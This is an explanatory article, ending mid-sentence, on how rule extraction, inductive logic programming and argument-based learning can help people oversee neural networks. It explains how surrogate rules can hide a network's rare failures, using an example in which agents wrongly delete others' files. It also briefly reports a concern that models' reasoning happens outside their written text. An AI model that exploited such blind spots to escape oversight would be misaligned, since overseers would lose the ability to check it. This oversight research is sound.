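# What symbolic rule learning and argument-based learning offer to the oversight of neural models

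## What could learned rules and expert arguments do for someone overseeing a neural network?

Symbolic rule learning is the branch of machine learning that produces statements people can read, usually of the form IF conditions THEN conclusion. In argument-based learning, a smaller neighbouring field, a human expert gives reasons for the right answer in particular cases, and the learning program has to respect those reasons. Most of today's prominent AI systems instead rely on neural networks, which can be very good at a task without giving the people responsible for them any readable rules.

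A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

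### Why a network does not come with reasons

When an ordinary program refuses a request, someone can find the line of code that caused the refusal, but a trained network has no such line. Its internal state is a long list of raw numbers called activations, which are the outputs of its units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such lists as opaque to a human reader.

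Researchers who tried to give each unit in a network its own meaning found units that respond to several kinds of feature. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. How general this problem is remains in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the early evidence. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open language model that about 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job, and offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing what each unit does would not by itself explain a decision, because the decision depends on how a great many units combine. Working that out is hard even in tiny networks. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, of those the Alignment Research Center has studied, the largest that its researchers believe they more or less fully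 understand has 32 parameters (adjustable numbers). A substantial effort to understand one with 432 parameters failed, and current language models have up to trillions.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a shortcut for oversight. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing concern that more of a model's thinking is happening outside that text. Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted its main effort from fully explaining network mechanisms to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

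### Distilling, checking and constraining

An overseer here is anyone responsible for what a network does, such as a safety team, a regulator, or a hospital that has bought a diagnostic system. Suppose the network screens requests from a company's software agents to delete files, and outputs "allow" or "refuse". The overseer wants to know what the network does, check it against a requirement, and stop it from breaking that requirement. For example, the requirement might be that the network must never allow the deletion of a file belonging to somebody else.

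Distilling a network means condensing its behaviour into rules. Checking it means using rules to find out whether it meets a requirement, and constraining it means using rules or reasons to limit what it learns or outputs. Doing one of these well does not ensure the others. An excellent summary may describe a network that breaks the requirement, and a filter can block every forbidden deletion even if nobody understands the network.

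Rule extraction derives rules from a trained network. For yes-or-no inputs x1, x2 and so on, a typical rule is IF x1 AND NOT x2 AND x5 THEN class 1. Some methods only query the network and record its answers, while others analyze its units. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 distinct methods, the earliest from 1988, most of them meant for networks with no more than three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). These methods are mainly useful for distilling. They can also help with checking, because a program can search a short rule list for violations more easily than it can search a network. However, finding no violations in the rules is informative about the network only to the extent that the rules match it.

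Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules in first-order logic, a language with variables and relations. The rules combine predicates, which are named properties or relations such as owner(File, Person). The learner receives positive and negative examples, which show what should and should not follow, and background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules that somebody supplies in advance, such as who owns which file. It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. For example, it might learn may_delete(Person, File) IF owner(File, Person), which covers every person and every file. A rule over fixed yes-or-no inputs could express this only if somebody had already made "the requester owns the file" one of the inputs. If the examples are labelled with the network's own outputs, the learned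 rules distil the network. If they are labelled with the correct decisions, the rules can be used to check the network, constrain it or replace it.

In argument-based machine learning (ABML), an expert attaches reasons to some of the examples, and the learned model must use those reasons to explain them. For example, an expert might say that a request should be refused because the file belongs to another person. The learner then cannot explain that refusal by the hour of the day alone, even if the hour happens to separate refusals from approvals in the data. ABML therefore constrains a model through reasons for single cases rather than through general prohibitions. In the 2007 version by Možina and colleagues, which Rago, Čyras and colleagues review in *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), the constrained model is a set of rules learned from tabular data. Applying the idea to a neural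 network takes a further step. Rago and colleagues also report that experiments across the wider field mostly use small, basic datasets, and that user studies to support the presumed benefits of argumentation are missing.

### What the scores measure

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a rule set or a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in an answer), whose purpose is to imitate a network. Let R(x) be the surrogate's output for an input x, N(x) the network's output and h(x) the correct output. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines the two main scores over a set of test inputs:

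fidelity = 1 − P( R(x) ≠ N(x) )

accuracy = 1 − P( R(x) ≠ h(x) )

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, while accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct output. Comprehensibility, or how well a person can understand and use a rule set, has no comparable formula, so researchers often approximate it by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. These counts are convenient but don't show whether the conditions mean anything to the reader.

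Zhou's main observation is that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong, because a surrogate cannot match both the network and the truth. If a network with two possible outputs is right 95% of the time, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to it may have any accuracy from 90% to 100%, depending on whether the disagreements fall on the network's correct answers or on its mistakes. A surrogate with 100% fidelity repeats the network's mistakes and has exactly the same accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports an empirical example from regression, the prediction of numerical values. Linear surrogates tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

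Even when a surrogate matches a model's outputs, it may reach them differently. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement on outputs) from internal fidelity (agreement on how they are reached). A common test of internal fidelity compares the importance rankings of the input features in the two models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the original model never uses. An overseer who took that rule as a description of the original would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

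Fidelity can also be high on inputs from the same source as the training data and poor on others, so a score depends on which inputs it covers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to match brackets, and then simplified the networks' internal representations. On bracket patterns familiar from training, a version reduced to four dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Another simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Neither simplification consisted of rules, but a rule set fitted to familiar inputs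 faces the same risk, and an overseer should worry most about a simplification that appears to perform better than the original.

Fidelity everywhere is a much stronger demand, since it requires R(x) = N(x) for every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews methods that meet it for tree ensembles, which are models that pool the votes of many decision trees. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile such an ensemble into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. They also showed that deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. For neural networks, *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a procedure that breaks a network down completely into a rule list, with 100% fidelity by construction. The list is long, and a shorter selection of its rules is easier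 to read but no longer agrees with the network everywhere.

### Five failures in a thousand

Suppose the network that screens deletion requests wrongly allows an agent to delete somebody else's file on 5 of 1,000 test requests and decides the other 995 correctly. Surrogate A is a tidy rule list that never predicts a wrongful approval. Surrogate B predicts all five, but also predicts a wrongful approval on 20 requests that the network refused.

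| | Agrees with the network on | Fidelity | Failures it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 995 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Surrogate B | 980 of 1,000 | 98.0% | 5 of 5 |

An overseer who picks the surrogate with the higher fidelity will pick A and learn nothing about the network's misbehaviour. With B, the overseer would have 25 requests to check, five of which are real failures. Choosing by accuracy is even worse, because surrogate A decides all 1,000 requests correctly by leaving out the misbehaviour, and so scores 100% while the network scores 99.5%.

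The usual preference for short rule sets tends to have the same effect. Rudin describes many rule learners as minimising the fraction of errors plus a penalty λ for each additional term in the model. With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point, or 10 errors per 1,000 training cases. The same objective can be used to fit a surrogate, with the network's outputs in place of the correct answers. A rule that captured all five wrongful approvals would cut disagreement with the network by 0.005 but add a penalty of 0.01, so the optimal surrogate omits it.

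All this assumes that the test set contains the failures. If 5 in 1,000 requests fail, a random sample of 200 will contain no failures about 37% of the time. If one in a million fails, a test of 1,000 requests will almost always show no failures, but a billion requests in use would produce about a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the largest of those probabilities to volumes up to a thousand times greater than the test. Such a forecast gives the overseer a failure rate, to which a good rule would add the condition under which the failure occurs.

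A single fidelity figure is nearly useless for oversight without a breakdown. The overseer needs to know what share of the network's failures the surrogate predicts, how many false alarms it raises, and how the test inputs were chosen. A guarantee that the surrogate agrees exactly with the network over a stated region of inputs would be better still. Methods that require exact agreement only on plausible inputs make the problem easier, but they may exclude the odd request that an attacker would write.

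### Explain the network or replace it

Rules can explain a network that stays in use, or they can replace it. Zhou calls the first rule extraction for neural networks and the second rule extraction using neural networks, and argues that researchers had confused the two. An explanation should aim at fidelity to the network, while a replacement should aim at accuracy. If the rules in an explanation are more accurate than the network, that is a defect, because they no longer describe how the network works. Fidelity doesn't matter for a replacement, since the network is discarded, so Surrogate A might be a very good replacement even though it is a bad explanation.

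Rudin argues for replacing opaque models with readable ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which explanations to trust. If it agreed perfectly, nobody would need the original model. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A learned list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is not a neural network (experts designed it from surveys), so the comparison concerns the value of complexity in general. Rudin also claims that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and that readable models let analysts find mistakes in the data. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the performance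 of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

The complete rule lists of *NN2Rules* agree with their networks on every input, but a list can do that and still be too long for a person to follow. This weakens one step in the argument, Rudin's claim that a model with a perfectly faithful explanation would itself be interpretable.

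The case for explaining a neural network rather than replacing it with an interpretable model rests mostly on performance. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stand-alone decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, even when an algorithm finds the best possible tree. In the *NN2Rules* experiments, even networks small enough to decompose completely were more accurate than the interpretable alternatives on most datasets. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision, and that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computation to build. Nobody has a rule list that can hold a conversation or write software the way a language model does. Many overseers also have no say in the choice of model, because the network is already in service and they have to understand,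 check or limit it.

Rudin's policy proposal fits this division fairly well. It would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This would favour rules in many credit-scoring and bail decisions, but would not change the use of language models.

Some systems use a rule list to decide inputs inside a region it can handle and a black-box model to decide the rest. Their designers report accuracy and transparency, which is the share of inputs that the rules decide. If rules decided 900 of the screening network's 1,000 requests, transparency would be 90%, but all five wrongful approvals could still be among the other 100.

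## How are rules read out of a trained network, and how faithful are they?

Rule extraction methods differ mainly in how much they use the network's internal structure. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted them on this basis into three groups in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and most later reviews kept these groups. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit and then combine them into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and fit rules to them. Eclectic methods do some of both, for example by using the weights to find which inputs an output depends on and then learning rules from the network's outputs.

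An overseer who can reach a network only through a supplier's interface has to use a pedagogical method, because the other methods need the weights. The 1995 taxonomy also covers portability, meaning how far a method depends on the network's design and training. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method constrained if it requires changes to the network or special training. Such a method is little help with a network already in service.

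### Reading one unit

Decompositional methods begin by working out which combinations of inputs make each unit fire. Take a unit with four yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, that fires when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d exceeds 3. If d is off, any two of a, b and c add up to at least 4, which is enough, but a alone gives exactly 3, which is not. If d is on, it subtracts 2, and the sum exceeds 3 only when a, b and c are all on. Two rules therefore describe the unit exactly:

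IF at least two of a, b, c AND NOT d THEN the unit fires

IF a AND b AND c THEN the unit fires

"At least two of a, b, c" is an m-of-n condition, which is true when at least m of the n conditions listed hold. Without it, the first rule splits into three plain conjunctions (conditions joined by AND), one for each pair. Three are manageable, but the number grows very fast with more inputs. A unit that fires when at least 25 of its 50 inputs are on can be written as a single m-of-n rule, but it needs about 1.26 × 10^14 conjunctions, one for each possible choice of 25 inputs. A short selection of these would miss nearly all the inputs the rule covers, because each conjunction covers only about one in 34 million of the possible inputs, and a thousand would cover 0.003% at most.

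Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, describes two early algorithms for extracting rules from neural networks. SUBSET searches for sets of weights that are large enough to make a unit fire. The number of sets to consider grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Its successor, MofN, groups similar weights and then produces m-of-n rules.

Treating similar weights as equal can change what a unit does. In the example above, replacing the weights 3, 2 and 2 with their average changes none of the 16 possible answers. If the threshold were 2.5 instead of 3, the same replacement would change two answers, the one for a alone and the one for b, c and d together. The rules would then match the unit on 14 of the 16 answers, a fidelity of 87.5%.

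In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik reported in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that rules extracted from networks for problems in molecular biology closely reproduced the networks' accuracy. These networks had started from rules supplied by experts. However, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) say in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that nobody could recover the experts' knowledge from such networks after training, because it was spread over many units. Both reports can be right, since extracted rules may match a network's accuracy without being the rules its designers put in.

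Many units produce graded outputs, and the older decompositional methods cause a further loss by rounding these to on or off. Iqbal's own eclectic method, HERETIC, avoids this by training the network with an activation function so steep that its units behave almost like switches, which makes the method a constrained one. HERETIC then learns a decision tree for each unit from the values that pass through it, and replaces every hidden unit named in the output rules with that unit's own rules until only the original inputs remain. Iqbal admits that the resulting rules would be as incomprehensible as the network, so HERETIC has to shorten them with a standard program for simplifying logical formulas.

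### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took the pedagogical route in the mid-1990s. They had found that methods restricted to plain conjunctions typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree whose tests can be m-of-n conditions, and it needs nothing from the network except answers. It works as follows:

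1. The network labels all the training examples, and the tree starts as a single leaf that contains them.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where a further test could remove the most disagreement. It scores each leaf as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs.
3. It generates extra inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and the network labels them. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.
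4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time to make an m-of-n test.
5. It queries the network again about each new branch. If it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there receive the same answer, the branch stays a leaf. Otherwise the branch joins the queue for further splitting. The process ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

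Ordinary tree learners have fewer examples to learn from as the tree gets deeper, and generating inputs solves this problem. Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets, with networks that had at most one hidden layer of 40 units. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and the standard tree learner C4.5 71.0%. TREPAN's trees also used fewer tests, in one case 10 instead of 155.

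Iqbal objects that a pedagogical method has to relearn the task from a network that makes mistakes, when it could have learned from the data. TREPAN's accuracy results count against this objection, at least on these datasets. The objection also doesn't apply if the aim is to explain the network, because the tree should then reproduce the network's mistakes too.

TREPAN's settings are a bigger worry for oversight. Suppose the file-screening network wrongly allows 5 in every 1,000 requests that reach some branch. The branch passes the 95% test, so TREPAN makes it a leaf and the tree doesn't show the failures. The scoring formula has a similar effect. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A leaf that 0.5% of inputs reach cannot score more than 0.005, even if the tree is wrong about every one of them, so TREPAN uses its 15 tests on higher-scoring leaves first. An overseer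 could tighten the stopping test and give more weight to dangerous errors, but this would require more queries and a larger tree.

TREPAN also draws the value of each feature separately when it generates inputs, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Querying the network with these inputs reveals little about its behaviour in ordinary use, although it may turn up behaviour that a normal test set would miss.

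### An exact list and what happens when it is cut

*NN2Rules* describes a decompositional method that uses neither sampling nor rounding. It handles networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when a linear function of its inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant) is positive, and off otherwise. It outputs the value of that function when on and zero when off. For each unit in the first layer, the algorithm lists the combinations of input values that switch it on or off, together with the linear function that applies in each case. Then, at each later unit, it combines the lists from the units that feed into it, adds up their linear functions, and splits any case where the new unit could be either on or off. At the output, every case has a definite answer. Because the cases cover all possible inputs and no step is approximate, the full list always agrees with the network.

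The worked example in *NN2Rules* is a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or unripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each of its two hidden units outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. The output unit fires when the sum of these outputs is at least 1. The algorithm therefore returns two rules, that a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, and that it is ripe if it is red and big. Every other tomato counts as unripe.

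The guarantee applies to yes-or-no decisions on inputs that take a limited number of values. In the experiments, the values of each numerical feature were first sorted into three bins, so the rules describe networks that take only the bins as input. The networks had two hidden layers, with 6 and 3 units, and were trained to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery admits a child and whether a car is acceptable. The experiments compared the full list of rules with a shortened list containing only the rules that at least one training example satisfied.

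| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in cut list | Fidelity of cut list | Fidelity of cut list on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Some of these lists are very long for such tiny networks. The Adult Income data allow only 108,864 different inputs, so a computer could run the network on all of them. Writing down every distinct positive case in the training data would take 1,793 rules, a seventh as many as in the full list. The lists are long partly because the algorithm saves time by always processing the features in the same order, which splits single rules into several longer ones.

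The last column of the table matters most for oversight. For the nursery task, deleting 38 of the 280 rules leaves overall fidelity at 98.5%, but the shortened list reproduces only about half of the network's errors. No training example satisfied the deleted rules. When the network outputs yes for an unfamiliar input because of such a rule, the shortened list outputs no. The percentages fit counts of 17 out of 32 errors for Nursery and 7 out of 13 for Cars, so the samples are small, but the drop is too large to ignore. *NN2Rules* concludes that its lists can safely be shortened to make them easier to understand. That may be true for someone who wants a general idea of how a network behaves, but an overseer looking for its failures should keep the full list and search it with a program.

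A simplified TREPAN, which used only the training data, reproduced 87.5% of the errors on Nursery and 38.5% on Cars. Neither kind of short summary was reliably better at describing failures.

### The trade between fidelity and size

How much fidelity is lost by shortening a rule list varies by dataset. On Adult Income, fidelity is still 99.2% with 4% of the rules, while on Cars it drops to 94.5% with 90% of them. Bonasera and Carrizosa repeat the advice that an explanation method should not be judged at a single point on this trade-off, and a curve of fidelity against the number of rules would be more useful than one figure. For oversight, a second curve should show fidelity on the network's errors. Finding good short lists is also hard in principle. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, as is learning them directly from data.

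Shortening a rule list can make it more accurate but less faithful to the network. On the contraception data, the network and its full rule list were both right 64.7% of the time, and the shortened list was right 65.4% of the time. By Zhou's standards, the shortened list is a slightly better replacement for the network than the full list but a worse explanation of it. An earlier algorithm by Zhou and colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and the reverse under another, so users had to decide what the rules were for before choosing a configuration. For either purpose, Zhou also asks for consistency, meaning that rules extracted after separate training runs give the same answers.

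### Rules from image networks

Rules about individual pixels would mean little, so extraction methods for image networks build rules from features inside the network. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called kernels or filters, across an image, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns these maps into true-or-false symbols. It adds up the absolute values in a kernel's map and counts the kernel as true for an image if the total exceeds the kernel's average total over the training images. A tree learner then finds combinations of true and false kernels that predict the network's output. The symbols record which patterns are strongly present, but not where they are or exactly how strong.

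Townsend and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, a standard image network, which they trained on ten tasks that each involved telling apart three kinds of road scene. They extracted 25 to 36 rules per task from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 kernels. On validation images, the rules were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network on average, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 20.8 points depending on the scenes. The most accurate set had 25 rules and was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 94.8% for its network. Longer rules improved fidelity. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowered accuracy, and the rule set grew exponentially with the number of layers.

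To make the rules readable, a person named each kernel after looking at the ten images that activated it most. One of the rules is IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street. It would be a poor definition of a street in general, but this network only had to distinguish streets from forest roads and desert roads. The same rule accounts for one of the network's mistakes, a forest scene with people and no grass that both the network and the rules classified as a street. The rule therefore describes in words a condition under which the network fails, which is what an overseer would hope to get from rule extraction.

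The names given to the kernels are the weakest part of the rules, however. Townsend and colleagues could not find a clear common feature for one kernel and settled on "TreesMisc". A wrong name would not change the fidelity score, because a program computes the score from the kernels without using their names. A rule could therefore match the network perfectly and still mislead readers.

### Training a network to suit the rules

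A group at the University of Texas at Dallas developed this approach into a system called NeSyFOLD. Its rule learner writes general rules with exceptions, such as flies(X) IF bird(X) AND NOT penguin(X). A labelling program names the filters by comparing them with images in which every pixel is already labelled with an object. The extracted rules then replace the network's final layers and produce the classification. Rule sets need to be small to be useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that people's ability to understand such a model falls sharply as the number of predicates grows.

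Rule sets from early versions of NeSyFOLD were often less accurate than the networks they came from. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute this to rounding the filter outputs after training, which had not prepared the filters for it. They assign a few filters to each class and add a second term to the training objective, which pushes those filters towards 1 for images of their class and all the others towards 0. By the end of training, the outputs are close to true or false, so rounding changes them little. Compared with the best earlier version of NeSyFOLD, accuracy improved by 9% on average and the rule sets shrank by 53%. Accuracy came within 3% of the original network's.

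Vision transformers are harder to turn into rules than convolutional networks because they let every patch of an image exchange information with every other, and so have no ready-made detectors for local patterns. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) therefore replaces the final classification layer with a layer of concept units, trained to give similar outputs for images of the same class, keep each output close to 0 or 1, and activate only a few units at a time. Rules learned from these units make the final decision, and the combined model was about 5% more accurate than a standard vision transformer.

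By Zhou's distinction, these systems are good replacements for the original networks, not explanations of them. If the transformer result means a difference of five percentage points in accuracy, the new model and the standard one must disagree on at least 5% of images, so the rules cannot fully describe the standard one. Most of the new model is also a neural network. An overseer can read how it gets from "bed" and "lamp" to "bedroom", but not how the network detected a bed in the image.

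Perreault and colleagues go further by building the whole network out of units that represent AND and OR, so that its rules can be read off directly. Given only final positions in tic-tac-toe and whether X had won, their network recovered the winning rules exactly. They tested it on tables of ready-made features, not on raw images.

### Describing vision models as they are

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests FLUENT, a method for describing the decisions of existing vision models, on 12 models. FLUENT selects a rule for each image but leaves the model's own prediction unchanged. On a synthetic benchmark, it recovered the right rules 96.7% of the time for one vision transformer. Its success depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Two versions of the same convolutional network both classified more than 94% of images correctly, but rule accuracy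 was 93.7% for one and 54.0% for the other. A model can therefore classify images well without containing the concepts needed to build the right rules.

One weak classifier in the same benchmark was right on 39.0% of images, while the labels implied by the selected rules were right on 85.3%. The two must have disagreed on at least 46% of images, and in those cases the rule did not explain the classifier's decision. Such a disagreement could still serve as a warning that the classifier may be wrong. It would be less useful on the second dataset, of bee pictures, because the rules there were less accurate than the classifier for every model tested.

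*AtomEx* (2026) shows how much a fidelity score can depend on the choice of test images. Its method approximates a vision transformer's decision about one class, such as "beagle", with a scorecard that adds and subtracts whole-number points for visual features. The tests give equal weight to images that the transformer accepts and images that it rejects, so a scorecard that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Most randomly chosen images of other things are easy to reject. Two scorecards had fidelity of 96.1% and 92.8% against related classes, but only 67% and 85% against the five classes that the transformer treats as most similar.

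## What does inductive logic programming add, and how far does it scale?

Most of the rules in the previous section describe one input at a time using a fixed list of features, such as the colour and size of a tomato. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules about how any number of things are related. This suits chemistry, where a molecule is a set of atoms joined by bonds. By 2000, researchers had used ILP in drug design and to predict which chemicals cause cancer or mutations.

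Given background knowledge B and a set of positive and negative examples, an ILP system searches for a set of rules H, called the hypothesis, that meets two conditions:

B and H together entail every positive example.

B and H together entail none of the negative examples.

To entail an example is to imply it logically. The user also states which predicates the rules may contain, and usually how many variables and conditions they may have. Several hypotheses often pass both tests, so *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) adds a cost function that assigns each hypothesis a number. The optimal hypothesis has the lowest cost.

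### A rule that a table cannot express

Suppose a company's software agents change files when employees tell them to. Ann instructs bot1 and owns file f1, while Ben instructs bot2 and owns file f2. The background knowledge contains these facts:

instructs(ann, bot1), instructs(ben, bot2), owner(f1, ann), owner(f2, ben)

The positive examples are may_change(bot1, f1) and may_change(bot2, f2). The negative examples are may_change(bot1, f2) and may_change(bot2, f1). One rule accounts for all four:

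may_change(Agent, File) IF instructs(Person, Agent) AND owner(File, Person)

The variable Person occurs in both conditions, so whoever gave the instruction must also own the file. Neither Ann nor Ben appears in the rule, so it also applies to an employee who joins next year.

An ordinary rule learner would take each request as a row in a table, with one column for the instructor and one for the file's owner. It could learn IF instructor = ann AND owner = ann THEN allow, and then the same rule for Ben. Unless somebody added a column for whether the instructor owns the file, a company with 500 employees would need 500 such rules, and none of them would cover a new employee.

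Chains of instructions are harder still for a table. If bot1 passes Ann's job to bot3, which passes it to bot4, the table needs a new column for every step. An ILP system can learn a definition that refers to itself:

acts_for(Agent, Person) IF instructs(Person, Agent)

acts_for(Agent, Person) IF instructs(Other, Agent) AND acts_for(Other, Person)

These two rules cover a chain of any length.

### Two ways to search

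Progol (1995) and its successor Aleph (2001) start from one positive example and generalise it. Suppose B also records that f1 is a draft, that Ann works in finance and that Ben works in sales. Aleph would then proceed as follows:

1. It picks a positive example, say may_change(bot1, f1).
2. It collects every fact connected with that example and replaces the names with variables. The result is the most specific rule that covers the example: may_change(Agent, File) IF instructs(Person, Agent) AND owner(File, Person) AND draft(File) AND works_in(Person, Department).
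3. It looks for a better rule among those that keep only some of these conditions, beginning with the shortest. Four conditions allow 16 combinations. If the score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones, the rule with no conditions scores 2 − 2 = 0, and the full rule scores 1 − 0 = 1. The shortest rule with the top score of 2 keeps only instructs and owner.
4. It adds this rule to the hypothesis, removes the positive examples that the rule covers, and starts again with any that remain.

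An overseer with a record of one wrongful approval could use it as the starting example, and Aleph would search for a general rule that covers it. But because Aleph picks rules one at a time, the finished set may be longer than necessary.

Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, proposes complete hypotheses and learns from the ones that fail. It hands the search to a solver, a general-purpose program for finding solutions that satisfy a list of constraints, and repeats three steps:

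1. Generate: the solver produces a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints so far, trying small ones first.
2. Test: Popper checks the hypothesis against the examples.
3. Constrain: if the hypothesis fails, Popper works out which other hypotheses must fail for the same reason and excludes them.

Suppose the first candidate is may_change(Agent, File) IF owner(File, Person). Every file has an owner, so this rule allows every change, including the two negative examples. Any more general hypothesis would also allow those two, so Popper excludes all such hypotheses. The next candidate, may_change(Agent, File) IF draft(File), wrongly lets bot2 change f1 and fails to let bot2 change f2. Adding conditions can only make the rule cover less, so Popper excludes every version with more conditions as a complete solution. The rule that combines instructs and owner passes the test. Each failure can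 rule out many hypotheses, and Popper can find optimal hypotheses and rules that refer to themselves.

### Errors in the examples and missing concepts

Real examples contain mistakes, and a learner that had to fit them all would often find nothing or produce very long rules. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILASP, a system that minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to explain. For oversight, this carries the same danger as the preference for short surrogates. If a network has made three wrongful approvals with a penalty of 1 each, and explaining them would take a rule of length 4, ILASP treats them as noise because their total penalty is only 3. But each example has its own penalty, so an overseer could set it to 2 for wrongful approvals. Their total penalty would then be 6, and ILASP would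 learn the rule.

Some concepts are clumsy to define with the given predicates. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of learning what a grandparent is from "mother" and "father" alone, which takes four rules, one for each combination. A learner that can invent a predicate defines inv(X, Y) as "X is the mother of Y or X is the father of Y", and then needs only one rule for grandparents. The invented predicate means "parent", but the system labels it only "inv", so somebody has to give it a meaningful name.

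Differentiable ILP replaces the step-by-step search with the kind of training used for neural networks. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced the best-known version, ∂ILP, in 2018. It requires templates that fix the form of the rules. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, do without templates. In the type of network they build on, every possible condition has a weight, the weights into each unit add up to 1, and the unit outputs

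(weighted sum of the true conditions − d) / (1 − d), or 0 if this is negative

With two conditions weighted 0.5 each and d = 0.5, the unit outputs 1 if both are true and 0 if only one is, so it acts as AND. After training, the conditions whose weights exceed a threshold become the written rule. Dropping the others can make the rule slightly less faithful to the unit. For example, if the weights were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and the threshold removed the last condition, the rule would be fully true whenever the first two conditions held, but the unit would output only 0.8 if the third were false.

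Gao and colleagues apply this to unlabelled images. Their system groups similar images, represents the groups with variables and inserts placeholders for unknown relations. A language model then puts the placeholders into words.

### How fast the search grows

With 10 two-place predicates and 4 variables, there are 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 possible conditions. A rule with four of them can have any of about 26 million bodies (the part after IF). Small increases in any of these numbers make the total much larger:

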